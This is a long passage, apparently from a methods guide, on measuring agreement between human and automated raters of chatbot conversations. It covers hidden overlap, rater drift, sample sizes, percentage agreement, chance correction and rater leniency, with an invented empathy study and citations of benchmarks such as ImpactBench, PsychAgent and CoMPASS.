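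Taplin and Reid (1973), in *Effects of Instructional Set and Experimenter Influence On Observer Reliability*, looked for a way to prevent the drop. They trained 18 undergraduates to code a videotape of mothers and children until each student reached at least 70% agreement with a prepared standard on two consecutive days. Then they told six that nobody would check their work, six that they would check a random 20% of it, and six that they would check only on days announced in advance. In fact they compared every session with the standard. Agreement fell from 81% to 65% as soon as training ended, and the three groups did not differ significantly. The students with announced checks agreed with the standard more on the two check days than on the days before and after.

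Agreement fell even further in Reid and DeMaster, *The Efficacy of the Spot-Check Procedure in Maintaining the Reliability of Data*, a working paper on observers of preschool children at play. One pair agreed 82% of the time on the last day of training and 27% the next day, when they believed they were watching different children. Two other pairs, who expected announced checks, averaged 76% and 72% on check days but 57% to 66% on other days. The samples are tiny, but the pattern is the same as in the larger experiments.

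Observers can also adjust to whoever is checking them. In *Measuring the Reliability of Observational Data* (Romanczyk, Kent and colleagues, 1973), two assessors used slightly different versions of the same code, and observers who knew which assessor would check them shifted towards that assessor's version. Similarly, a junior clinician who knows that the head of department is the second rater might give the scores they expect the head to give.

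If raters know which conversations are shared, their agreement on those conversations is therefore likely to be higher than it would be on the rest. Hiding the overlap makes them about as careful with the shared conversations as with the others, so the agreement figure reflects their ordinary work. It doesn't necessarily improve their ratings. The students who expected random checks declined about as much as those who expected none, although with six students in each group a modest benefit could easily have gone unnoticed.

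The drop is probably smaller for clinicians who score transcripts. The students had to record fast-moving behaviour in more than twenty categories, while a clinician can reread a reply before choosing between a 3 and a 4. Some of the students' drop may also reflect harder material, since Taplin and Reid found a correlation of −0.52 between agreement and the complexity of the behaviour being watched. But hiding the overlap takes almost no effort. Each rater gets one list of conversations in which the shared ones look like the others, and the raters agree not to discuss cases until scoring is over. They can know that some conversations are shared, as long as they don't know which.

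### Spreading the overlap over the rating period

A rater's standards can change over weeks of scoring, which researchers call drift. An expert who has read 80 bland replies may start giving a 4 to any slightly warm reply, or may tire of the chatbot's stock phrases and start marking them down.

Many studies put all the overlap at the start, where it can't detect this. *Using Learning Progressions to Guide AI Feedback for Science Learning* (Xia, Yuruk and colleagues, 2026) evaluated AI feedback on school students' chemistry answers. Two coders practised on 20 pieces of feedback, double-coded a random 20% of the whole set, and then divided the rest between them. Their agreement was high, from 89% to 100%, but it is evidence only of how they coded just after training. They coded the rest in effect under the same condition in which the 1970s observers did worse.

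*Assessing the inter- & intra-reliability of a customised volleyball performance analysis system* found almost no drift over nine months of data collection, but warned that early reliability doesn't guarantee later reliability. In *Good role models?*, a study of videos of parents brushing their teeth, a second observer coded 10 randomly chosen videos, which revealed that the person coding the brushing movements had drifted.

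The remedy is to scatter the shared conversations through the whole rating period. For example, in *Investigating the Impact of AI-Supported Self-Coaching as a Professional Development Model*, a recent study of early-childhood teachers, a second observer independently recorded at least 30% of the sessions. The researchers chose these sessions at random from every phase of the study, and the first observer did not know in advance which ones they were.

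In the invented empathy study, A and B could each rate 10 shared conversations a week for five weeks. This is enough to notice a large drop in agreement but not a gradual decline. Ten conversations are too few for a meaningful weekly percentage, and even a comparison of the first 25 with the last 25 has a margin of error of about 27 percentage points either way if agreement is around 60%. Shuffling the order of each rater's list protects the main results more directly. Otherwise, if A reads one chatbot's conversations in the first week and another's in the fifth, any drift in A's ratings will look like a difference between the chatbots.

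Two raters can also drift away from the written anchors together, particularly if they discuss cases with each other. They will still agree, so the double-rated conversations won't reveal the drift. To detect it, researchers can mix a few conversations from the first week into the last week's list, or include some that an outside expert has already scored.

### How many conversations to share

Researchers often describe the overlap as a percentage, and 20% is a popular choice. But how precisely they can measure agreement depends mainly on the number of shared conversations. If the raters gave the same score to a proportion $p$ of $n$ shared conversations, the approximate 95% margin of error is

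$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At 60% exact agreement this works out as follows.

| Shared conversations | Margin in percentage points | Range |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 21 | 39% to 81% |
| 50 | 14 | 46% to 74% |
| 100 | 10 | 50% to 70% |

The formula does not include the size of the whole collection. That size matters a little if researchers care only about the conversations at hand, because they have already had some of them rated twice. With 50 shared conversations, the margin shrinks from 14 points to about 12 if the collection has 250 conversations, but stays at 14 if it has 25,000.

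The percentage of recordings scored twice can be a misleading guide to how precisely a trial measures agreement. The sugary-drinks trial scored 20% of its rated recordings twice and the epilepsy trial only 12%, but those were 8 and 30 recordings respectively. At 60% agreement, the margins of error would be 34 and 18 percentage points, so the epilepsy trial provides better evidence about agreement between raters.

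Nepal, Soh and colleagues (2027) make the same argument about a much larger collection in *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked*. They studied 17,930 messages between a career-advice chatbot and its users, and two people independently coded 200 of them, about 1%. The chatbot's messages and the users' messages had different codes, so each part of the codebook had 100 double-coded messages, enough for a margin of about 10 points. That margin is reasonable for common behaviours, but a sample of 100 contains few examples of rare ones. For instance, the chatbot challenged what a user had said in about 1% of its messages, so the sample would typically contain one or two cases.

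Halving the margin takes four times as many shared conversations. A margin of 5 points at 60% agreement would take 369, more than the whole invented study contains. Splitting the subset also widens the margin, to 19 points for each chatbot if the 50 shared conversations come equally from two chatbots. The formula fails when agreement is close to 0% or 100%. If two raters agree on all 20 shared conversations, it gives a margin of zero, yet raters who disagree on 14% of conversations overall would agree on all 20 about one time in twenty.

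*Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* (Globerson, Keeling and colleagues, 2026), a Google study of workplace skills, had a fairly large overlap between raters. It collected 373 conversations in which a person worked on a group task with AI teammates. Two raters from New York University scored the person, not the AI, from 1 to 4 on resolving conflicts and managing the project. About half of the conversations got a human rating and half of those got a second, so roughly 93 had two. This was a quarter of all the conversations but half of those with a human rating, so a reader needs to know which percentage a study reports.

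The raters could also answer "NA" if a conversation contained too little evidence. The researchers could compare scores only where both raters had given a number, so the subset for scores was smaller than 93. Anyone planning an overlap with a "not applicable" option should allow for such losses. Because they devoted a lot of rating time to second ratings, the researchers could measure chance-corrected agreement, which was between 0.45 and 0.64 even after several rounds of calibration.

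### ImpactBench and the metrics with one reviewer

For ImpactBench's main human check, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues recruited 19 specialists from outside the project, in fields such as psychology, communication and human-AI interaction, to look at 18 of the 809 metrics. Each reviewer read nine conversations per assigned metric, covering three scenarios and three chatbots, and judged whether the chatbot had passed, for a total of 297 ratings. Only four metrics, all from an existing test called HumaneBench, had more than one reviewer.

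The table below gives the figures for those four metrics. Exact pairwise agreement is the share of all possible pairs of reviewers who gave a conversation the same verdict (pass, borderline or fail). The last column is Krippendorff's alpha.

| Behaviour | Reviewers | Conversations | Exact pairwise agreement | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helps users learn step by step | 5 | 9 | 44.4% | 0.121 |
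| Corrects false impressions of intimacy | 5 | 9 | 73.3% | 0.521 |
| Suggests breaks or limits | 4 | 9 | 70.4% | 0.538 |
| Encourages real-world social contact | 5 | 9 | 70.0% | 0.497 |

Five reviewers rated the same nine conversations, which gives 90 comparisons between pairs of reviewers. On the learning metric, the two reviewers gave the same rating in 40 of them. The comments suggest that reviewers interpreted the metric differently. Some distinguished between supporting a learner's own reasoning and simply listing the steps, so a chatbot that listed the steps could pass under one reading and fail under the other. Reviewers also asked whether "real-world" contact includes talking to people online, and whether feeling close to an AI is always harmful.

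All four figures are uncertain, and Archiwaranguprok and colleagues did not calculate margins of error for them. With two raters sharing nine conversations, the margin would be about 32 points at 60% agreement. Having four or five reviewers narrows it but can't fully make up for having only nine conversations built on three scenarios. For each metric, the same panel judged all nine conversations, so the low figure for learning could partly reflect the five people on that panel. The conversations also came from an earlier set of chatbots than the one in the published results.

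The other 14 metrics had one reviewer for each of their nine conversations, 126 conversations in all, so agreement between reviewers can't be calculated for them. It can't be inferred from the four HumaneBench metrics either. Alpha varied from 0.121 to 0.538 among those four, which share a source, and at least ten of the other 14 came from different benchmarks, so agreement on them could plausibly be anywhere in that range or outside it. When a single reviewer failed a chatbot on one of these metrics, the verdict may have been obvious to any expert or a matter of taste. The 791 metrics that no outside expert reviewed are more uncertain still. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues say that the review does not validate the whole suite.

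In the project's headline check, the automated rater matched the experts' majority verdict in 83.3% of cases. A majority requires several reviewers, so this figure presumably comes from the 36 conversations with panels. If so, it is evidence about four metrics, and the experts hardly agreed on one of them.

With the same 297 ratings, the team could have had all 162 conversations rated once and 135 of them rated again by a second reviewer. Each metric would have had only seven or eight double-rated conversations, too few for a useful agreement estimate of its own. But the estimate across all 18 metrics would have been much better grounded, and the most contentious metrics would probably have stood out. The team would have lost the majority verdicts, since two reviewers who disagree have no majority. A team that mainly wants a trustworthy reference for its automated rater might reasonably prefer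 the panels.

### Fifty conversations with two scores

In the invented empathy study, the researchers drew the 50 shared conversations at random, mixed them into both clinicians' lists and spread them over the five weeks. The table shows how often each combination of scores occurred.

| | B gave 5 | B gave 4 | B gave 3 | B gave 2 | B gave 1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A gave 5** | 10 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
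| **A gave 4** | 2 | 14 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| **A gave 3** | 0 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| **A gave 2** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| **A gave 1** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | 12 | 24 | 12 | 2 | 0 | 50 |

The diagonal from the top left holds the conversations that both clinicians scored the same. There are 30 of them, or 60%, with a margin of error of 14 percentage points. Neither clinician gave any shared conversation a 1, so the table doesn't show whether they would agree on the worst conversations.

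The researchers still need one empathy score per conversation, but 50 of the 250 conversations have two. They can name a primary rater in advance and use that person's scores for the shared conversations. If the primary rater is A, then A supplies 150 of the scores and B only 100, so A's habits affect the results more. If they instead use A's score for 25 of the shared conversations, chosen at random, and B's for the other 25, each clinician supplies 125.

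Averaging the two scores uses the information in both and usually gives a less erratic result than a single rating. But it would give 18 conversations half-point scores such as 4.5, which no anchor describes. The two conversations that got a 5 from A and a 3 from B would become 4s, a score neither clinician gave. The 50 averaged scores would also be more reliable than the other 200, so the agreement between single scores would understate their reliability.

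Some teams have the raters discuss their disagreements until they settle on one score. This can correct oversights, such as a missed message, but a rater may also just defer to a more senior one. Agreement has to be calculated from the scores given before the discussion, since afterwards it would be 100%.

Researchers can also drop the disagreements, but this makes sense only for some purposes. To test language models as coders, Nepal and colleagues built an answer key from the career-advice messages that both people had coded alike, which were between 86% and 96% of the messages, depending on the kind of code. The key is clean, but the test is easier because it leaves out the messages on which the two people disagreed. Dropping disagreements from the empathy study would remove 20 of the 50 shared conversations.

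The least wasteful approach is to keep all 300 ratings and fit a model like the equation above, which estimates each rater's leniency together with each conversation's quality. This takes more statistical work and assumes that each rater is equally lenient on every conversation, which may not be true. Researchers should choose their method before they see the scores, because afterwards they will know which one makes the chatbot look best.

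## Percentage agreement

Two experts agree exactly on a conversation when they give it the same score. In the invented empathy study, clinicians A and B did so for 30 of their 50 shared conversations, so their exact agreement is 60%. Within-one agreement also counts conversations on which their scores differ by one point. There are 18 of these, so within-one agreement is 48 out of 50, or 96%. On the other two conversations, A gave a 5 and B gave a 3.

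The second figure, agreement within one point, comes from educational testing, where it is usually called adjacent agreement. *Creating and Evaluating K-12 GenAI Assessment Graders Through Context Engineering* (2026), which compares AI and human grading of school tests, gives the usual justification that a one-point gap often reflects an acceptable difference in interpretation. That is reasonable for empathy, where the line between a 4 and a 5 is blurry, but less so when a single point separates a harmful conversation from a mediocre one. If the anchor for 2 describes harm and the anchor for 3 does not, a 2 and a 3 still count as agreement, even though only one of the clinicians thinks the user came to harm.

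### What the scale contributes

Raters who ignore the conversations will still agree on some of them. If two raters pick scores from 1 to 5 at random, with every score equally likely, 5 of the 25 possible combinations match and another 8 differ by one point. The raters therefore give the same score 20% of the time and score within one point of each other 52% of the time. On a scale with $k$ points, these rates are $1/k$ and $(3k-2)/k^2$.

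| Points on the scale | Exact agreement at random | Within-one agreement at random |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 100% |
| 3 | 33% | 78% |
| 4 | 25% | 63% |
| 5 | 20% | 52% |
| 7 | 14% | 39% |
| 10 | 10% | 28% |

Stemler (2004), in *A Comparison of Consensus, Consistency, and Measurement Approaches to Estimating Interrater Reliability*, warns that agreement within one point would be surprising if it fell below 90% on a scale of 1 to 4. It is even less informative on a three-point scale. *ProactBench* (2026), a test of whether AI models offer useful help that the user did not ask for, has an automated rater mark responses as fail, partial or pass. The rater's verdicts matched the human majority on 29 of 45 items (64%) and came within one step on 42 (93%). The only way to miss by more than one step is to confuse a pass with a fail, and random marking would avoid that 78% of the time.

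Real raters also favour some scores over others, which raises chance agreement further. A gave a 5 to 40% of the shared conversations and B to 24%. If each had assigned scores at these rates without regard to content, both would have given a 5 to the same conversation about 10% of the time (0.40 × 0.24). Adding up all the matching scores in this way gives 33% exact agreement, and including neighbouring scores gives 80% agreement within one point. That is about 40 of the 50 conversations, compared with the 48 on which A and B agreed within a point.

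The 96% is also less precise than it looks. The usual formula for the margin of error is unreliable near 100%, but the Wilson interval, which works better there, runs from about 87% to 99%. Even the lower end is above 80%, so the clinicians were probably responding to the conversations. Their exact agreement is clearer evidence of this, since 60% is nearly double the 33% expected from their rating habits alone.

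### Three or more raters

For more than two raters, agreement needs a further definition. Vanbelle, Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, describe three possibilities: everyone agrees, a majority agrees, or researchers average the agreement over all pairs of raters. The last is the most common. If $R$ raters score a conversation and $m_k$ of them give it score $k$, the share of pairs that agree is

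$$\frac{\sum_k m_k(m_k-1)}{R(R-1)}$$

and the average of this over all conversations is the average pairwise agreement. The ImpactBench figures of 44% to 73% are of this kind.

Percentage agreement among three raters can vary widely depending on how agreement is counted. In the VERA-MH study by Bentley and colleagues, the three clinicians were unanimous on 336 of the 450 judgements, or 75%, and split two to one on 113. A unanimous judgement contains three agreeing pairs and a split one contains one, so 1,121 of the 1,350 pairs agree, or 83%. At least two clinicians agreed on 449 judgements, or 99.8%.

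Larger panels are less likely to be unanimous. If each rater independently passes 90% of conversations and fails the rest, any two raters agree 82% of the time, but a panel of three is unanimous 73% of the time and a panel of five only 59%. Rates of unanimous agreement therefore can't be compared directly between panels of different sizes.

A majority is much easier to reach than unanimity, and with three raters and two possible answers it is certain. In *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a test of how chatbots respond to simulated teenagers in distress, three clinicians reviewed each of 30 conversations and rated each safety criterion as not applicable, met, partly met or missed. At least two clinicians chose the same category in 612 of 658 cases (93%). Three people choosing at random among the four categories would produce a majority about 63% of the time. The average agreement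 between pairs of clinicians could be anywhere from 31%, if every majority was two to one, to 93%, if every majority was unanimous. Most of the cases concerned only whether a criterion applied, which is probably easier to judge than how well the chatbot did.

Average pairwise agreement can hide one unusual rater. Vanbelle and colleagues use an invented example in which five obstetricians classify 20 recordings of fetal heart rate as normal or abnormal. Their average pairwise agreement is 73%. One of the five calls recordings abnormal nearly twice as often as the others do. Pairs that include her agree on only 45% to 60% of recordings, while the other four average 88% among themselves. Stemler recommends reporting the lowest, highest and median agreement across pairs, which would expose such a case.

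### Synthetic users for health coaching

Agreement is often highest when the raters all prefer the same thing. In *Sleepless Nights, Sugary Days*, a study from Google and Verily, Yun, Yang and colleagues (2025) built simulated users to test AI health coaches. For sleep coaching, they started from the records of 68 real people, which included age group, sleep measurements and personality scores. A language model turned each record into a profile with a main sleep problem, goals and obstacles, then played that person in a conversation with the coach. For comparison, the researchers also created users from demographic information alone.

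Five evaluators trained by a clinical psychologist read each pair of conversations, one with each kind of user, and chose the conversation they preferred. All five agreed on 64% of the pairs, and at least four agreed on 91%. These figures can be converted to average pairwise agreement, because five evaluators form ten pairs of evaluators.

| How the five evaluators split | Share of cases | Agreeing pairs out of ten |
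|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 64% | 10 |
| 4 to 1 | 27% | 6 |
| 3 to 2 | 9% | 4 |

The average pairwise agreement is 0.64 × 1 + 0.27 × 0.6 + 0.09 × 0.4, or about 84%. If the evaluators had tossed coins, all five would have agreed in 6% of cases, at least four in 38%, and the average pair in 50%.

The evaluators overwhelmingly favoured the users with full profiles, and this shared preference raises all three figures. If each evaluator picked the user with the full profile 91% of the time, whatever the two conversations were like, all five would agree in about 62% of cases, at least four in 93%, and the average pair in 84%. The study found almost exactly these rates, so the agreement figures alone can't show that the evaluators noticed anything about particular conversations.

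Some of the agreement probably came from the conversations themselves. Yun and colleagues report a p-value of 3.7 × 10⁻¹², the probability of a result at least this lopsided if the evaluators had no preference. If the test used one pair of conversations for each of the 68 people, this p-value corresponds to a majority favouring the fuller user in 61 pairs and the simpler one in seven. If evaluators had picked the fuller user 91% of the time regardless of content, a majority would have favoured the simpler user in fewer than one pair on average.

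Agreement is much lower when people share no strong preference. Three annotators for *AttuneBench* (2026), a test of emotional intelligence in language models, also chose between two options. Pairs of annotators agreed 49%, 61% and 63% of the time, not far from the 50% expected if they had chosen at random. Researchers can also make agreement more likely by comparing options that clearly differ. For *PSI-Bench*, groups of five mental-health professionals picked the more realistic of two simulated patients, but the researchers compared only simulators at least four places apart in the benchmark's own ranking. The professionals would probably have agreed less about simulators ranked next to each other.

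### Reasons to report percentages

De Vet, Mokkink and colleagues (2013) argue in *Clinicians are right not to like Cohen's κ* that clinicians who ask about agreement want to know how likely a colleague is to give the same answer, which a percentage measures directly. In the empathy study, the two clinicians gave different scores to about 40% of the conversations they both read. Because the researchers chose these conversations at random, the estimate also applies to the 200 that only one clinician read. The other clinician would probably have scored about 80 of those differently, with a margin of error from 52 to 108. Only about eight of the scores would have differed by more than a point.

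Percentage agreement can also be calculated when every score is the same, but chance-corrected coefficients can't. In *The development and evaluation of the Patient-Controlled Admission Fidelity Checklist*, eight raters applied the checklist to 20 extracts from medical records and gave identical answers to five of its items every time. Agreement on those items was 100%, but kappa could not be calculated because the answers didn't vary. *Graph2Counsel* (2026), a project that generates simulated counselling sessions, reports Krippendorff's alpha for most of its expert ratings. For safety, it reports the percentage of sessions with consensus, because unsafe sessions were too rare for alpha to be reliable.

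A single percentage can hide disagreement about rare cases. De Vet and colleagues therefore prefer specific agreement, which is the probability that a second rater gives a particular answer when the first has given it. If both raters give an answer $a$ times and only one of them gives it $d$ times, specific agreement is $2a/(2a+d)$. In their example, two rheumatologists agreed on 38 of 46 sets of X-rays, or 83%. Specific agreement was 89% for "the joint damage has progressed" but only 56% for "it has not". In the empathy study, specific agreement is about 63% for a 5, 64% for a 4, and 50% for both a 3 and a 2. The figure for a 2 is based on only four ratings.

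Yun and colleagues' second experiment shows why this is useful. Three experts read 25 conversations between a diabetes coach and simulated patients and answered seven yes-or-no questions about each. All three always said yes when asked whether the patient demonstrated the obstacle in their profile, such as a lack of money or social support. When asked whether the patient's style of communication matched the profile, one expert always said yes and the other two each said no three times. All three said yes for 19 conversations, so the six no answers were about six different conversations. The two experts who sometimes said no agreed with each other 76% of the time, but their specific agreement on "no" was zero.

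### How percentages can be raised

The simplest way to raise percentage agreement is to use fewer categories. The table below shows the exact agreement between A and B on the same 50 conversations after some scores are merged. The last column gives the agreement they would have reached if each had kept their own score totals but assigned the scores without regard to content.

| Categories | Agreement | Expected without regard to content |
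|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 60% | 33% |
| 1–2, 3, 4–5 | 80% | 62% |
| 1–3, 4–5 | 84% | 63% |
| 1–2, 3–5 | 96% | 92% |

Merging categories raised exact agreement from 60% to 96%, although no rater changed a score. Merging is legitimate when a decision depends only on the merged categories, for example when researchers just want to know whether a conversation was acceptable, but it should then be planned from the start. *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2025) reports an early trial in which 15 clinicians used five response options. The team had reduced the rubric to four options by the time they analysed the ratings, so they counted "Missed Opportunity" and "Neutral" as the same answer. Two clinicians still gave the same conversation different ratings 57% of the time, and without the merger that share would have been the same or higher.

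When nearly all scores are 4 or 5, the scale works like a two-point scale. Two raters who read none of the conversations and give 5s to a random 70% of them and 4s to the rest will agree exactly about 58% of the time and within one point every time. That is close to the 60% that A and B reached by reading. The problem is likely to grow as chatbots improve. Belli and colleagues found that the automated rater in their early trials placed models close to the top of the scale, and they expected that later models might all reach it. If experts' scores also bunch at the top, agreement will rise without the experts getting any better at telling good conversations from bad ones.

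Within-one agreement is especially easy to raise because it is high to begin with. In *AI-Assisted Hypothesis Generation for Hospital Quality Improvement* (2026), a model's scores fell within one point of experts' ratings 77% of the time in one study and 71% in another, but the chance-corrected coefficients were only 0.38 and 0.32. Publishing the full table of paired scores, as de Vet and colleagues recommend, lets readers calculate any of these percentages and see which categories the raters used.

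## Differences between raters' average scores

Comparing two raters' average scores can show whether one is generally stricter, whereas percentage agreement shows only how often they differ. In the empathy study, clinician A averaged 4.16 on the 50 shared conversations and clinician B averaged 3.92, so the signed mean difference (A's average minus B's) is 0.24 points. The mean absolute difference, which averages the gaps between their scores regardless of who scored higher, is 0.44 points.

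Both figures come from the same 20 disagreements. A scored 15 conversations higher, by 17 points in total, and B scored five higher, by 5 points in total. The signed difference is (17 − 5)/50 and the absolute difference is (17 + 5)/50. They would be equal only if A had scored higher in every disagreement.

The average signed difference between two raters can be zero even if they disagree about every conversation. If A gives two conversations a 1 and a 5, and B gives them a 5 and a 1, both average 3. The signed difference is zero, but the absolute difference is 4, the largest possible on this scale. A study that reports only that its experts had similar averages therefore doesn't show that they agreed about any conversation. The absolute difference alone doesn't show whether one rater is stricter, because a value of 0.44 could come from one consistently stricter rater or from two equally strict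 raters who often disagree.

### The average gap and the gap on one conversation

The 0.24 is an estimate from 50 conversations. The standard deviation of the 50 differences is 0.69, so the approximate 95% interval for the average difference is

$$0.24 \pm 1.96 \times \frac{0.69}{\sqrt{50}}$$

or about 0.05 to 0.43. A is probably more lenient than B, but the difference could be trivial or nearly half a point. This is a paired interval, since it uses the two scores for each conversation together. Treating the scores as if they came from two separate sets of conversations would give an interval from −0.08 to 0.56, because it would add the variation in quality between conversations.

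Someone who wants to know how far apart the clinicians will be on one particular conversation needs a different range. The usual choice is the limits of agreement, which the statisticians Martin Bland and Douglas Altman popularised in the 1980s. They are the mean difference plus and minus 1.96 standard deviations of the differences, without dividing by the square root of the number of conversations:

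$$0.24 \pm 1.96 \times 0.69$$

This gives limits of about −1.1 to 1.6. Scores are whole numbers, so A will nearly always be within a point of B, as on 48 of the 50 shared conversations. With 200 shared conversations and the same pattern of scores, the interval for the average difference would narrow to about 0.14 to 0.34, but the limits would stay the same because more data doesn't make the two raters score more alike.

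The limits of agreement assume that the gap between the raters is about the same across the scale. Bland and Altman recommended checking this by plotting each difference against the average of the two scores. In the empathy study, A was 0.28 points higher on the 36 conversations whose two scores averaged at least 4, and 0.14 points higher on the other 14. Fourteen conversations are too few to show whether A's leniency depends on quality.

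### How leniency affects a comparison of chatbots

If two chatbots, X and Y, are equally good, but A scores all of X's conversations and B all of Y's, X will appear about 0.24 points better only because of the raters. Collecting more conversations shrinks the random error in each average but not the 0.24-point gap, so the gap eventually becomes statistically significant.

If A scores a share $a$ of X's conversations and a share $b$ of Y's, the false advantage for X is $0.24 \times (a - b)$. With shares of 75% and 25% it is 0.12 points. If both clinicians score each chatbot equally often, $a$ equals $b$ and the rater difference cancels.

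The difference between raters cancels only when chatbots are compared. If a chatbot must average 4 to be released, it would pass on A's average of 4.16 and fail on B's 3.92. If A and B rate equal shares, the average is about 4.04 and the chatbot passes, but it would have failed with two clinicians who scored like B.

### A rater who is strict with one system only

A rater's leniency may also depend on the system. The next table shows the average scores that each clinician would give after reading every conversation. B is stricter than A about chatbot X but not about chatbot Y.

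| | Chatbot X | Chatbot Y | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's average | 4.40 | 3.92 | 4.16 |
| B's average | 3.92 | 3.92 | 3.92 |
| A minus B | 0.48 | 0.00 | 0.24 |

The overall difference is still 0.24, but A thinks X is much better than Y and B thinks they are equally good. With balanced allocation, X would come out ahead by 0.24, which neither clinician would have reported. That lead is defensible as an average of two opinions, but it hides a disagreement about X that the researchers should look into. B may be marking X down for a habit that A hasn't noticed, or A may like X's style.

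Finding such a pattern takes many shared conversations. If 25 of the 50 come from each chatbot, the margin of error for how much the difference between the two raters changes from one chatbot to the other is about 0.38 points either way. A change of 0.48 points would just be detectable, while one of 0.2 would probably be missed.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) had enough ratings in *PsychAgent* to detect a small difference between raters' average scores. They built an AI counsellor and compared it with TheraMind, another counselling agent, and Qwen3-Max, a general-purpose model from Alibaba. Two graduate students with psychology-related training, labelled Human A and Human B, scored 522 dialogues from 1 to 5 on ethics, interaction, intervention and perception, for 2,088 ratings each. The model Gemini-3 scored the same dialogues.

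| System | Human A | Human B | B minus A | Gemini-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PsychAgent | 4.295 | 4.370 | 0.075 | 4.303 |
| Qwen3-Max | 3.943 | 4.024 | 0.081 | 4.039 |
| TheraMind | 3.743 | 3.649 | −0.094 | 3.573 |

Of the two students, Human B was about 0.02 points more lenient overall than Human A, but stricter on TheraMind. All three raters still put the systems in the same order. The smallest gap between neighbouring systems was 0.20 points, more than twice the largest difference between the two students on any system. The size of the gaps is less certain, because Qwen3-Max led TheraMind by 0.20 points in Human A's scores and by 0.375 in Human B's. If one student had been more lenient by the same amount on every system, this lead would have been the same for both.

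The overall difference is even more misleading for Gemini-3. Its ratings averaged only 0.022 points lower than Human A's, but they were 0.096 higher for Qwen3-Max and 0.170 lower for TheraMind, and these two differences mostly cancelled.

Between 79% and 82% of each rater's scores were 4 or 5, although 3 was the rubric's default and raters were supposed to use 5 sparingly. This left little room for one rater to be more lenient than another, so the overall difference of 0.02 is weaker evidence of a shared standard than it would be if the scores had been spread out. Clinicians with years of practice might also have used the scale differently from the students.

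### A coder with a different idea of persistence

Raters' averages can differ widely because the raters are measuring different things, and this can look like leniency. Chen, Shen and Tang (2026), in *Rolling With Resistance*, studied how language models respond when a client in motivational interviewing argues against changing. Three coders, each with two years of counselling training, scored 96 replies without knowing which model had written them. They used a scale from 0 to 3 for relational attunement (respect for the client's position and freedom to choose) and for goal persistence (keeping the conversation on the change the client came to discuss).

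On goal persistence, the second coder averaged 2.02, the first 1.42 and the third 1.23. Chen and colleagues attribute the gap to the second coder giving high scores to assertive replies that pushed the agenda, which they think confused persistence with pushiness.

Subtracting 0.7 points from the second coder's scores would align the averages but wouldn't produce agreement. The weighted kappa between the first and third coders was 0.65. The second coder's kappas with them were −0.18 and −0.08, slightly worse than chance. A coder who was only more lenient would have ranked the replies in roughly the same order as the others.

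The second coder wasn't necessarily wrong, however. Chen and colleagues define confrontation as high persistence combined with low attunement, and they told the automated rater that a reply that lectures the client can still score 3 for persistence. A coder who took this idea literally would give pushy replies high scores. But the automated rater, which had those instructions, agreed with the second coder least of all, with a kappa of 0.06 against 0.31 and 0.42 for the other two. So the literal reading can't explain all of the disagreement, and 96 replies are too few to show what explains the rest.

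### The bottom of the scale in CoMPASS

Raters can also rank conversations similarly but use the scale differently, which can change a study's conclusions. In *CoMPASS*, Singh, Keavney and colleagues (2026) tested whether chatbots encourage users to become attached to them. A language model played four users who gradually treated the chatbot as a person, a loved one or a substitute for other people. It also played the same users in control conversations without this escalation. The team ran 800 conversations with eight chatbots.

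Two automated raters, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2, scored every reply from 0 to 3 on seven signals. A 0 means the chatbot kept a boundary, a 1 is neutral, and a 2 or 3 means it reinforced the attachment, so higher scores are worse. GPT-5.2's averages were 0.49 to 0.80 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4's on the study's summary measures.

The two raters agreed well by the usual checks. The rank correlation between their overall scores for the 800 conversations was 0.80, and the correlation between their rankings of the eight chatbots was 0.98. Singh and colleagues had planned 24 tests, each comparing one chatbot's scores under one kind of pressure with its scores in the control conversations. But the two raters' scores led to different verdicts in 10 of the 24, and in 7 the effects went in opposite directions.

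The gap between the two raters' average scores varied: it was about 0.92 points in the control conversations and 0.66 across all conversations. If GPT-5.2 had added a fixed amount to every score, that amount would have cancelled in the subtraction and these tests would have come out the same. Claude Sonnet 4 gave a 0 to 52.4% of replies, while GPT-5.2 gave a 0 to 8.9% and a 1 to 61.4%. If a chatbot moves from keeping a boundary to a neutral reply under pressure, one rater records a rise from 0 to 1 and the other records two 1s.

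Singh and colleagues suspect that a clause in the rubric caused the difference. It says that ordinary empathy towards a distressed user should score 1 instead of 0 on the three signals about dependency, but GPT-5.2 seems to have applied it to all seven signals. The effect was greatest for the two Claude chatbots, which had the lowest scores in the control conversations. In GPT-5.2's scores, they appeared to do slightly better under pressure. No human scored the conversations, and Claude Sonnet 4 may not be the better judge of escalation because it also played the users.

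The 0.80 correlation comes largely from differences between chatbots, which are easy to see. Within a single chatbot's conversations, the correlation averaged 0.47 and ranged from 0.17 to 0.82. The 0.47 average is the relevant figure because the planned tests all compared conversations with the same chatbot.

### Correcting for leniency

The simplest remedy is to balance the allocation before scoring starts. This doesn't require an estimate of raters' leniency, but it removes the effect completely only if each rater is equally strict with every system. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, tested balancing on machine translation. Three professional translators per document had marked errors in the output of 15 English–German and 13 English–Chinese systems. The researchers simulated thousands of smaller studies by sampling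 from these ratings, then checked how often two studies with the same design ranked the systems consistently.

Rankings were much more stable when the same translator rated every system's version of a document. For English–German, they were about twice as stable as when translations were assigned without this rule. Giving each translator an equal number of translations from every system, but from different documents, also helped, though generally less. Rating the same document also removes differences in document difficulty and in a translator's taste for particular kinds of text. For chatbots, the equivalent would be for one expert to read every chatbot's conversation with the same simulated user, although the conversations will diverge as the user reacts.

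Riley and colleagues also found that rating each document once gave more stable rankings than rating half as many documents twice. The researchers warn that other tasks may differ, and counting errors in a translation is probably less subjective than scoring empathy. But the result suggests that a team that only wants to rank chatbots should double-rate only about as many conversations as it needs to measure agreement.

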